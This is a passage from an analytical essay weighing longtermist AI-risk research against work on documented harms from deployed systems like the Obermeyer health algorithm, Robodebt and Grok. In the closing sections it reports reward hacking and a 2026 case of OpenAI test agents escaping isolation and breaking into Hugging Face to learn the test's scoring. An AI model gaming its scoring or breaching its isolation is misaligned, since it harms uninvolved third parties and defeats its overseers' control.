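Conley and Kelly insist that they haven't disproved any single finding. The effects may be large, but the data can't show it. They also didn't re-run Nunn's test using distances or the comparison of immigrants' children, which are some of the best evidence. The immigrant comparison is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on where people live now, although their ancestral countries still cluster on the map. In *Persistence* (2020), Hans-Joachim Voth accepted that some researchers had misread their data or searched for a significant result, but he concluded from a survey of the field that persistence is real. He suggested studying when it breaks down, which is also what someone hoping to change the long-run future would most want to know.

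If both effects are real, they show that practices can have consequences for centuries, which modestly supports step 3. But several centuries is far short of the millions of years in Tarsney's and Thorstad's models. More seriously, the people who adopted the plough did not intend to keep women out of the labour force 3,000 years later. A funder needs effects that people can foresee and steer, and persistence studies mostly document unintended ones.

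### Whether abolition had to happen

The end of legal slavery is a better precedent, because people brought it about deliberately and it has lasted. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses it to argue that the values a society ends up with can depend on what a small group does at the right moment. He relies on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British campaign against slavery might easily never have begun. Plenty of Britons had disliked slavery for decades without organising against it. Brown argues that the American Revolution changed this, partly because each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty. He thinks opposing the slave trade then became a way for Britain to recover its moral standing.

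If slavery was dying for economic reasons anyway, the campaigners mattered much less. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition followed the decline of the Caribbean plantations. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still a large and growing part of British trade when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Most of the evidence since has favoured Drescher on that point.

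It is harder to show that nobody else would have ended slavery if the British campaign had failed. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, and enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. These cases suggest that several forces were pushing toward abolition, but they influenced one another, so they aren't independent. Some gains were also fragile. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Brazil kept slavery until 1888, and both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in the 20th century. History happened only once, so the most anyone can reasonably say is that abolition might have come much later, or not at all in some places.

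That is still useful to longtermists, since delaying abolition by even a century would have been a catastrophe for millions of people. But it is awkward for the replacement claim, because the abolitionists were trying to stop a wrong that people were suffering at the time, and they collected evidence about slave ships and plantations, not the distant future. What may be the best example of a deliberate change to the long-run future therefore shows that work on present-day harms can produce one.

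### Growth curves that reach infinity

Some forecasts of AI's effects draw on thousands of years of history. For most of the past 10,000 years the human population grew by a tiny fraction of 1% a year, but in the 1960s it grew by about 2%. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that growth sped up because more people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it. In a poor farming society, better technology mostly feeds more people rather than making each person richer, and the extra people then have further ideas.

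In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population P, which gives

dP/dt = aP², and so P = 1 / (a(T − t)),

where a is a constant and T is the date at which P becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and an endless series of doublings fits into 2,000 years. Ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, never does this.

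Kremer checked the idea that larger populations develop technology faster against population estimates going back a million years. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another when the ice melted around 10,000 BC. By about 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Everyone on tiny Flinders Island had died. This ranking fits the theory and doesn't depend on estimates of ancient population growth, but five regions are very few data points.

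People have already taken such a curve too literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and announced, partly in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. For the start of 2025, their formula gave about 96 billion people, but the true number was about 8 billion. Growth had stopped following the curve because richer families began to have fewer children.

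In 2020 David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a more careful model to total world output since 10,000 BC. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of outcomes. Its median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman didn't believe output would become infinite, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth makes it look and could collapse as well as explode.

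AI might restore the link between higher output and more minds, because a richer society could build more artificial researchers whatever happened to birth rates. Tom Davidson made this argument for Open Philanthropy in 2021. It applies the feedback loop from the intelligence explosion to the whole economy.

Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the spoof paper on large machines, doubts that the historical part of this argument adds much. Estimates of the world's population in the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million, and earlier figures are little better than guesses. He also found that the case for steady acceleration depends heavily on the Industrial Revolution. The evidence that growth kept speeding up during the thousands of years before it is weak.

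An alternative is that the growth rate jumped twice, with farming and then with industry, and stayed roughly constant in between. This fits the data about as well as a smooth law does. But a smooth law would put the next acceleration within decades, while two past jumps show that jumps are possible and give almost no evidence about when a third would come.

Garfinkel seems right about this. The growth series are useful for showing that a century of steady 2% or 3% growth isn't a law of nature, so nobody should dismiss faster growth as absurd. But whether AI will cause it depends on whether AI systems can replace researchers, and prehistoric population estimates don't help answer that.

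### How good people are at forecasting

Early predictions about AI were too optimistic. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought ten scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of the field's main problems in one summer. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can.

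Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, no matter when it was made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to be exciting but too far away to be checked soon. Experts' dates were similar to everyone else's, and the forecasts disagreed so widely that most had to be wrong.

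Forecasts about other technologies have been more accurate. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and it found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. In that field, Kahn and Wiener had a steady trend to follow, the falling cost of computing.

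In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, also at Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on whether people can forecast anything ten or more years ahead. He found little, because most old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong and hardly any include a probability. The experiments showing that some people forecast much better than others mostly used questions that resolved within about a year. Nobody has properly measured the accuracy of long-range forecasts, so there is no good evidence that people can make them well or that forecasts for 2100 are worthless.

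More recently, experts have underestimated progress in AI, whereas Simon overestimated it. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel how AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. The institute's earlier work had found similar underestimates on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

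One reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant five solved. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, three different problems in all, so by that count GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI systems could already solve. The reader has a point about the limits of a single score, but the experts were forecasting the best single score, and their forecast was badly wrong.

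The two kinds of error also don't cancel out. Simon's date for machines doing everything people do was too early, while the recent panel underestimated how fast machines would improve on one narrow test. A forecaster can underestimate test scores and still overestimate their practical importance, and Narayanan and Kapoor think many people in AI make the second mistake. The record mainly supports forecasting with wide ranges. A funder shouldn't build a plan around human-level AI arriving in a particular year, such as 2030 or 2060, or treat an expert's late date as a reason to wait.

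There is also some reason for optimism about research here. The panel's mistake became clear within weeks because the institute had asked a precise question and recorded the answers. The top quarter of its superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-range questions, had predicted at least 60% by 2030. If they keep doing better than the rest, funders will learn which forecasters to rely on.

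### Warnings that people acted on

A correct forecast does no good if nobody acts on it. Longtermists often cite two cases in which scientists saw a danger early and acted. Katja Grace wrote a case study of each in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. He assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing on uranium. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. In 1940, with Europe at war, American journals began to hold papers back, and Enrico Fermi withheld his finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from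 graphite and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

Szilard came to regret the outcome of his other warning. He drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American programme. Germany never came close to a bomb, and in 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the American bomb on Japan.

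The other case is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. The American government turned these precautions into guidelines the following year and relaxed them within a few years, once the microbes had proved much less dangerous than Berg's group had feared.

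Both cases are mixed successes. Szilard was right about the physics but overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb, and the Asilomar scientists took sensible precautions against a danger that was probably small. People also remember these two cases because the warnings led to action, and nobody has counted the early warnings that colleagues ignored.

AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor continue the argument of their essay, uses pandemics to show how badly governments prepare for disasters. In 2019 a group that the World Health Organization and the World Bank had convened warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels had made recommendations since the flu pandemic of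 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after Covid, governments paid for only a fraction of what the panels thought necessary.

A few dozen physicists and biologists could act on their own warnings because they controlled the dangerous work and stopping it cost the public nothing. Preparing for a pandemic requires many governments to spend money every year on measures whose success voters will never see. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation, although a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

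A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so a few people could slow the work down, as biologists did at Asilomar. But the companies compete for enormous sums of money, and one refusal could undo an agreement, as Joliot-Curie's refusal to withhold his fission results did in 1939.

The pandemic case is the most troubling of the three for anyone deciding what to fund. More study of the future wouldn't have helped much, because the 2019 forecast was already good enough. Governments lacked a reason to act. If AI is similar, the next pound might do more good funding political science, or the history of how governments came to take some other danger seriously, than funding another estimate of extinction risk.

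### Whether failed prophecies are a reason for doubt

A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal draws a more sceptical lesson from history. The journal belongs to the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research organisation that favours technological solutions. The essay's two writers say they are not experts in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from predictions of apocalypse. They think the debate about human extinction from AI needs the same treatment. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the remedies are less sweeping than either side expects.

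Failed environmental predictions are easy to find. Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The decade had terrible famines, but none on that scale, and food production grew faster than population. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade as people used them up. All five became cheaper in inflation-adjusted terms, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.

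But the analogy depends on which warnings one counts. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. They were right, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the chemicals out. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) found that 10 of 17 global warming projections published between 1970 and 2007 matched what later happened, and 14 did after correcting for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The environmental record therefore suggests trusting warnings based on a tested physical mechanism more than those that extend a trend in resource use. People disagree about which kind of warning AI takeover is, since there is a mechanism but nobody has tested it at the scale that matters.

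The record of past warnings is hard to interpret for two other reasons. A warning that people act on looks false afterwards, as the ozone warning might have if governments had banned the chemicals sooner. And nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so we would expect every such prediction so far to have failed. Those failures are therefore weaker evidence against extinction than they seem, though this doesn't make extinction likely.

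The essay is stronger when it examines particular arguments than when it relies on the analogy. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, looked for ways that AI could cause human extinction. It ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The Breakthrough Journal essay reasonably asks why an AI system able to take over that much industry unnoticed couldn't also make more warheads. This objection doesn't depend on the history of environmentalism.

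The essay is less convincing on recent incidents. It compares them to test flights, in which engineers push an aircraft to extremes to find out how it fails. But a test flight that harmed bystanders would get little credit for finding the aircraft's limits, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that had no part in the test.

The essay accepts that people could use AI to cause catastrophes, and says that fear of extinction has drawn attention away from them. So even if its analogy holds, the essay counts against only one part of the research on the future of intelligence, the study of AI systems that turn on their makers, and it supports research on misuse.

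### Reasons to study past wrongs that don't depend on prediction

So far we have considered history as evidence about the future. If that were its only value, historians would have to be judged as forecasters are, by how well their work predicts the future, and there would be no case for historical research that predicted nothing.

Most historians would reject the idea that history matters only for its use to the future. People want to know the truth about what happened to their families and countries for its own sake, and it is bad to believe a false account of a massacre even if the belief never causes another one. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn make a milder claim in a summary of their research on the plough. They write that history isn't all that matters, but that nobody can fully understand cultural differences today without it.

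Victims also have a claim to the truth, and sometimes to redress. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending. All of it went to the slave owners, and most of the people they had enslaved had to keep working for them without pay until 1838. British taxpayers finished repaying the money borrowed for this only in 2015. Historians at University College London have since traced the payments to some 46,000 individual claims, so anyone can look up which families and firms received the money. Crary argues that nobody can tell what justice requires without this kind of history. Whether or not she is right about longtermism, a country does need to know who owes a debt before it can settle it.

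Research on past wrongs also shows how institutions fail, including ones that people still rely on. From 1932 the United States Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Doctors had an effective cure, penicillin, by the late 1940s. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, complained in 1966, but a panel of doctors reviewed the study in 1969 and decided to continue it. It ended in 1972 only because Buxtun told a journalist. The service had qualified staff, a complaints process and a formal review, and none of them stopped the study. Congress passed a law on research ethics two years later. The value of the rules that grew out of it was clear without a forecast, and American researchers who experiment on people still work under them.

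These reasons refute the replacement claim, since a world that stopped studying its past would lose things that better forecasts can't replace. They are weaker objections to the marginal claim, because universities already employ many historians, and someone can think the truth about slavery matters a great deal and still believe the next researcher would do more good elsewhere.

Bostrom's own argument about deadlines is a reason to collect some historical evidence now. He suggested leaving eternal questions to more capable successors, because the answers will still be there. But much of the evidence about the past will be lost as witnesses die, paper rots and governments destroy files. A superintelligence in 2100 might solve any mathematical problem left to it, but it couldn't interview survivors who died before anyone recorded their testimony.

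## Documented harms from AI in use and the case for putting them first

In October 2016, the month of Hawking's speech, the journal Nature published *There is a blind spot in AI research* by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, and Ryan Calo, a law professor. Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems that hospitals, courts, banks and employers already used. They had just helped to organise four workshops for the White House, and they complained that there was no agreed method for measuring how these systems affect people over time.

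One of their examples shows the kind of research they wanted. In 2015 a team reported on a program that predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would develop complications. It usually did well, but it advised doctors to send home patients with asthma, which makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the program treated them as safe. The reason for the error would be easy to miss without knowing the hospital's rules, because the data alone didn't explain it.

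Crawford and Calo wanted lawyers, sociologists, philosophers and others to study how an AI system affects everyone involved, from the first idea to daily use, and to ask whether anyone should build it at all. They call thought experiments about superintelligence valuable but insufficient, and ask funders to invest much more in studying deployed systems, which comes close to arguing that additional funding should go to present problems first.

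### What some systems did to people

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The study compared patients' risk scores with how ill they were, using records for about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 white patients at one academic hospital. At the score where the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

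The program predicted how much each patient would cost, as a substitute for how much care they needed, and didn't use race. Because Black patients had less access to care, they cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Governments have made worse mistakes with simpler tools. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned nothing for half the year while on benefits, then worked the other half at A$2,000 a fortnight. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system compared that average with the zero she had truthfully reported while on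 benefits, and wrongly calculated that she owed money. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Anyone could do the averaging on paper, so Robodebt counts as a harm from AI only under a very broad definition.

The Dutch tax authority used a program that learned from past cases to pick out childcare benefit claims for checking. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the program treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials who received a high-risk case saw no explanation of the score. The authority often demanded that families repay a whole year's benefit over small errors, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The program influenced which families came under suspicion, but most of the financial damage came from the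 repayment rule, which people had made.

A more recent case involved Grok, a far more capable system made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users had the chatbot undress people in photographs on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced there in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The count doesn't distinguish adults who had consented from those who hadn't, and children can't consent.

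### Nature's editorial and Huw Price's reply

In 2023 hundreds of scientists and company executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected that June. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. It called for people who study AI's harms, and people from communities at particular risk, to take part in the summit that Britain was planning. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted that demand disapprovingly and complained that the editorial had dismissed what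 it considered the larger risk without engaging with it.

Huw Price, the first academic director of the Leverhulme Centre, made the same complaint at greater length. He and Matthew Connelly, a historian then running CSER, wrote in their reply, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), that it is absurd to assume people can't worry about two things at once. Price developed the rest of the argument alone in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The title is a slogan for the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be for anyone to safely ignore it.

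Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that made the rubber seals for its boosters had warned that it was too cold to launch, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price thinks an AI that could kill everyone should have to meet a far stricter standard, and offers as a rough guide commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even that may be too lax, because a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average.

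Price doesn't claim to know whether AI poses an existential risk. He argues that the burden of proof is unequal, because wrongly dismissing such a risk would do much more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. By that standard, Nature's editors needed very strong evidence to call the warnings "fearmongering", and he doubts they had it.

Price seems right about the editorial. But his principle can only show when a risk should no longer be ignored, not how much to spend on it. Several other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, easily pass the same test. The principle therefore supports the minimum claim without showing that the next pound should go to the future of intelligence. Price asks only for a community that works on both kinds of risk. His reply affects some of the arguments for putting present-day harms first much more than others, so each has to be considered separately.

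### Firmer evidence

Researchers can use records to check what a deployed system has done, but no such records exist for superintelligence. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, make this argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They want policy to follow reproducible research, and say that too much of the evidence about powerful AI comes from companies that profit from it. For instance, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems that weren't in its training data, but nobody outside the company could test the claim because OpenAI wouldn't disclose the data.

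Price answers the general point with an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because it would be terrible to send home someone who is having a heart attack. The comparison works as a defence of acting on weak evidence, but it is less helpful to a funder. Doctors can use a cheap test to identify the patients in danger, and they know how to treat them. A researcher who worries about superintelligence has no such test or treatment.

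Hanna and Bender went further and called it a fantasy that powerful machines might go rogue. They wrote in early 2024 that language models have no ability to reason, and compared them to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. This part of their case is much less convincing now, but their objection to companies testing their own products still holds. It also applies to Anthropic's figures, discussed earlier, on how much Claude speeds up the company's research.

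The evidence on present-day harms is also more limited and more disputed than the argument suggests. Obermeyer and colleagues warned that they had studied only one algorithm at one medical centre, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper. Sometimes the facts are clear but the harm is disputed. Crawford and Calo cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a program that American judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly marked as high-risk. The company that sold the program replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups, since Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

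An invented example shows how both could be right. Two groups have 1,000 defendants each, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the program flags | 300 | 180 |
| Others it flags by mistake | 200 | 120 |
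| People who won't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of them it flags by mistake | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet an innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to receive one. Mathematicians have proved that, when the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make flags equally reliable for both groups and also give them equal rates of both kinds of error. So even when good data establish exactly what a program did, whether it was unfair remains a moral question. Studying present-day harms therefore requires philosophy too, although the facts are firmer than in the study of the far future.

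### Victims who can be named

Everyone harmed by Robodebt was an identifiable person who had received a letter demanding money. Many of them joined a court case, and the government had to pay them back, a remedy that isn't available to people who might be born in 2500. Curran's objection to adding up tiny chances of benefit, covered under the moral arguments, also favours people who face a large and definite loss.

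Price's reply does little to answer this argument, because his principle concerns the size of a loss and the argument concerns who has a claim to help. But the contrast between named and nameless victims is less sharp than it looks. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the hospital program passed over many Black patients who needed care, but not which of them would have avoided a stroke or heart attack with more help. Most of those patients presumably never knew that the program had scored them. And if an AI catastrophe comes in 2040, nearly all the adults it harms will be people who are alive and have names today.

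As with reparations, whoever caused a harm must compensate the victims before funding anything else. The Australian government had that duty to the victims of Robodebt, but a philanthropist who had nothing to do with the scheme does not, so the argument from named victims doesn't determine what an outsider should fund next.

### Mistakes people can find and fix

After finding the fault in the hospital program, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with its manufacturer to make it predict a mixture of health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same scores, and the change reduced this gap by 84%. Others have since made such faults easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a tool on the same type of problem. With records from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, the tool identified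 the biased measure and helped to choose a better one.

Research of this kind can also correct mistaken ideas about the remedy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a 2024 paper, shows that giving a program more information to improve its predictions can make them worse when the program is predicting the wrong thing. If police patrol one district heavily, for example, people who live there are more likely to be arrested than people elsewhere for the same behaviour. Adding their address makes a program better at predicting arrests but can make it worse at predicting crime.

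Feedback makes research much more valuable. Suppose each proposed remedy has a one-in-five chance of working. After five attempts there is a 67% chance that at least one has worked, and a researcher who can see the results will know which one to adopt. Without results, a funder may pay for the right remedy and then abandon it for a wrong one. Price concedes that people can't learn about new catastrophic risks by trial and error. The need for feedback is the best argument for putting present-day harms first. Because it concerns tractability, it would hold even if everyone agreed that the future matters enormously.

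Price's asymmetry is an answer, though. If one harm can be repaired later and another never can, people have a reason to prevent the irreparable one first. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the irreparable harm is and whether anyone knows how to prevent it. The earlier calculations lacked numbers for both.

People also don't always correct the mistakes they could correct. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way probably needed a change in the law, but officials went ahead. Welfare recipients, journalists and legal experts explained the error in public for years before Robodebt ended. The problem was already understood, as it was with pandemic warnings, so another lawyer in 2018 would probably have helped the victims more than another study.

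### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Hanna and Bender think companies talk about extinction partly because it draws regulators' attention away from wage theft, discrimination and the use of artists' work without payment. They point out that AI companies' 2023 promises to President Biden were voluntary and contained hints of theoretical disasters. Bender still held this view in 2026. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), a summary of a BBC article, she describes the warnings as part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power.

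Price dismisses suspicions about motives. One of his rules for dealing with new risks is that people whose interests are at stake have a reason to discredit whoever gives the warning, as the managers did before the Challenger launch. That is fair to academics such as Stuart Russell, who has no product to sell. It is a weaker defence of the companies, because the people giving the warning and the people who want to launch often work for the same firm. A company's interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2026 that many of those who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong.

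In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres broadened this criticism in *The TESCREAL bundle*. The name combines the initials of seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements back to early 20th-century eugenics. They argue that the same ideas, and often the same donors, lie behind both the race to build AGI and the campaign to make it safe, which would mean that the people warning about the danger helped to create it.

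The history matters for judging whom to trust with money and influence, but an idea with an ugly origin may still be true. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument from engineering. A manufacturer can test a bridge or a toaster because everyone knows what it is for and what conditions it has to withstand. Nobody can specify these things for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres would build systems with defined purposes instead. Many people who fear extinction would agree, so this argument counts much more against building AGI than against studying its risks.

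None of this shows that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present-day harms. The next section covers surveys and experiments that have tested whether it does.

### Whether anyone has to choose

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were having the wrong argument. He preferred to distinguish people who build AI because it is intellectually interesting from those who build it to benefit society. Most presentists and futurists would belong to the second group.

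In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that people concerned with the long run should care about today's policies and collaborations because these could constrain what is possible later. People concerned with today's problems, in turn, could use long-term forecasts to prepare. Another paper, *Bridging the gap*, borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from legal theory, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, a campaigner against Robodebt and a person who fears superintelligence might both support a right to outside inspection of powerful software without first converting each other.

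A bolder version of this view holds that present-day harms are part of the danger to civilisation. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. The standard example is a war between great powers. They argue that AI already in use can also be a risk factor, by speeding up arms races, strengthening surveillance or giving companies power over governments. In 2021, when Australia proposed to make technology platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

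A risk factor could be important even if it never destroys anything by itself. Suppose civilisation faces a 0.1% chance of irreversible collapse each year, which adds up to 4.9% over 50 years. If distrust and faulty institutions double the yearly risk to 0.2%, the total becomes 9.5%, and they would account for almost half of the danger. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer possible causal routes and no measurements, so nobody knows whether the real effect is a doubling or a rise of a hundredth of 1%.

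In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) develops the idea into a full alternative to the usual story of a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence takes over abruptly. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from. She explains this with the methods engineers use to study failures in electricity grids. A small fault spreads along the connections between systems, other faults amplify it, and beyond some threshold the whole network changes state.

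In her scenario, set in 2040, fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, nobody believes official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that governments are too distracted to stop.

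Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity losing its future. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and cites how quickly Covid spread. But most economies recovered from Covid within a few years, which makes it an awkward example for her. Her scenario also relies on very large events, including an attack on the electricity supply of three continents and AI-designed pathogens, which people who worry about sudden catastrophes already study. The general mechanism seems plausible, but the evidence that it could end in permanent collapse is about as speculative as the evidence about superintelligence.

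Her practical recommendation doesn't depend on that last step. She wants central oversight of the most advanced systems, along with many specialised bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She would give accumulating social harms as much research attention as the failure of superintelligence.

The accumulative argument bases concern for present-day harms on their risk of contributing to collapse, which would leave some of them hardly mattering at all. Surveillance and loss of trust would rank high. An unfair hospital program would rank near the bottom, since it is hard to see how it could bring down civilisation, and its patients would get lower priority than people in the far future. Anyone who thinks those patients matter for their own sake needs another argument as well.

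Narayanan and Kapoor show that people can support much of the work longtermists support while rejecting both longtermism and the claim that AI itself is likely to end humanity. They complain of poor preparation for pandemics, a problem they credit effective altruists with seeing, and make the same complaint about cybersecurity, where few specialists even model a failure of the whole internet. They also take slow damage seriously, such as chatbots sending fewer readers to news sites than search engines did. But they think AI mainly amplifies existing weaknesses, and they propose making society better able to withstand shocks, whatever the cause.

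Resilience is attractive because it helps under many different forecasts. Backup power and better-funded hospitals would help after a cyberattack, but they wouldn't do much against a superintelligence actively trying to defeat them, a scenario Narayanan and Kapoor consider unrealistic. Whether resilience is enough therefore depends on the unresolved dispute about capability and power from the case for step 2.

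### A forecast that came true

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and other AI researchers, appeared in June 2016, four months before Crawford and Calo's article. One of the problems it described was "reward hacking", in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. Most of the paper's examples were hypothetical, and a reader who put present-day harms first could reasonably have left them for later.

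Something similar seems to lie behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents it was testing isolated, but many of them worked together on the attack. METR investigated and reported that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. As with the hospital program, people gave a system a measurable substitute for what they wanted (cost in place of illness, a score in place of honest work), and the system followed the substitute.

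The break-in is evidence that researchers were right to study the problem early. A danger that sounded speculative in 2016 had a real victim within ten years, so anyone who puts present-day harms first now has a reason to work on controlling AI agents. The break-in also weakens Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, because the early research addressed a problem that later became real.

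The incident doesn't confirm the larger forecasts. The attack did no known damage to ordinary people, and the companies involved could investigate it and tighten their controls, as people do after ordinary technical failures. A system that breaks into a company to study a test is a long way from one that could take over a country. Ten years is also a short time, so the incident supports research on the next decade or two of AI but is almost no evidence about whether anyone can usefully study the year 3000.

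### Where the choice is real

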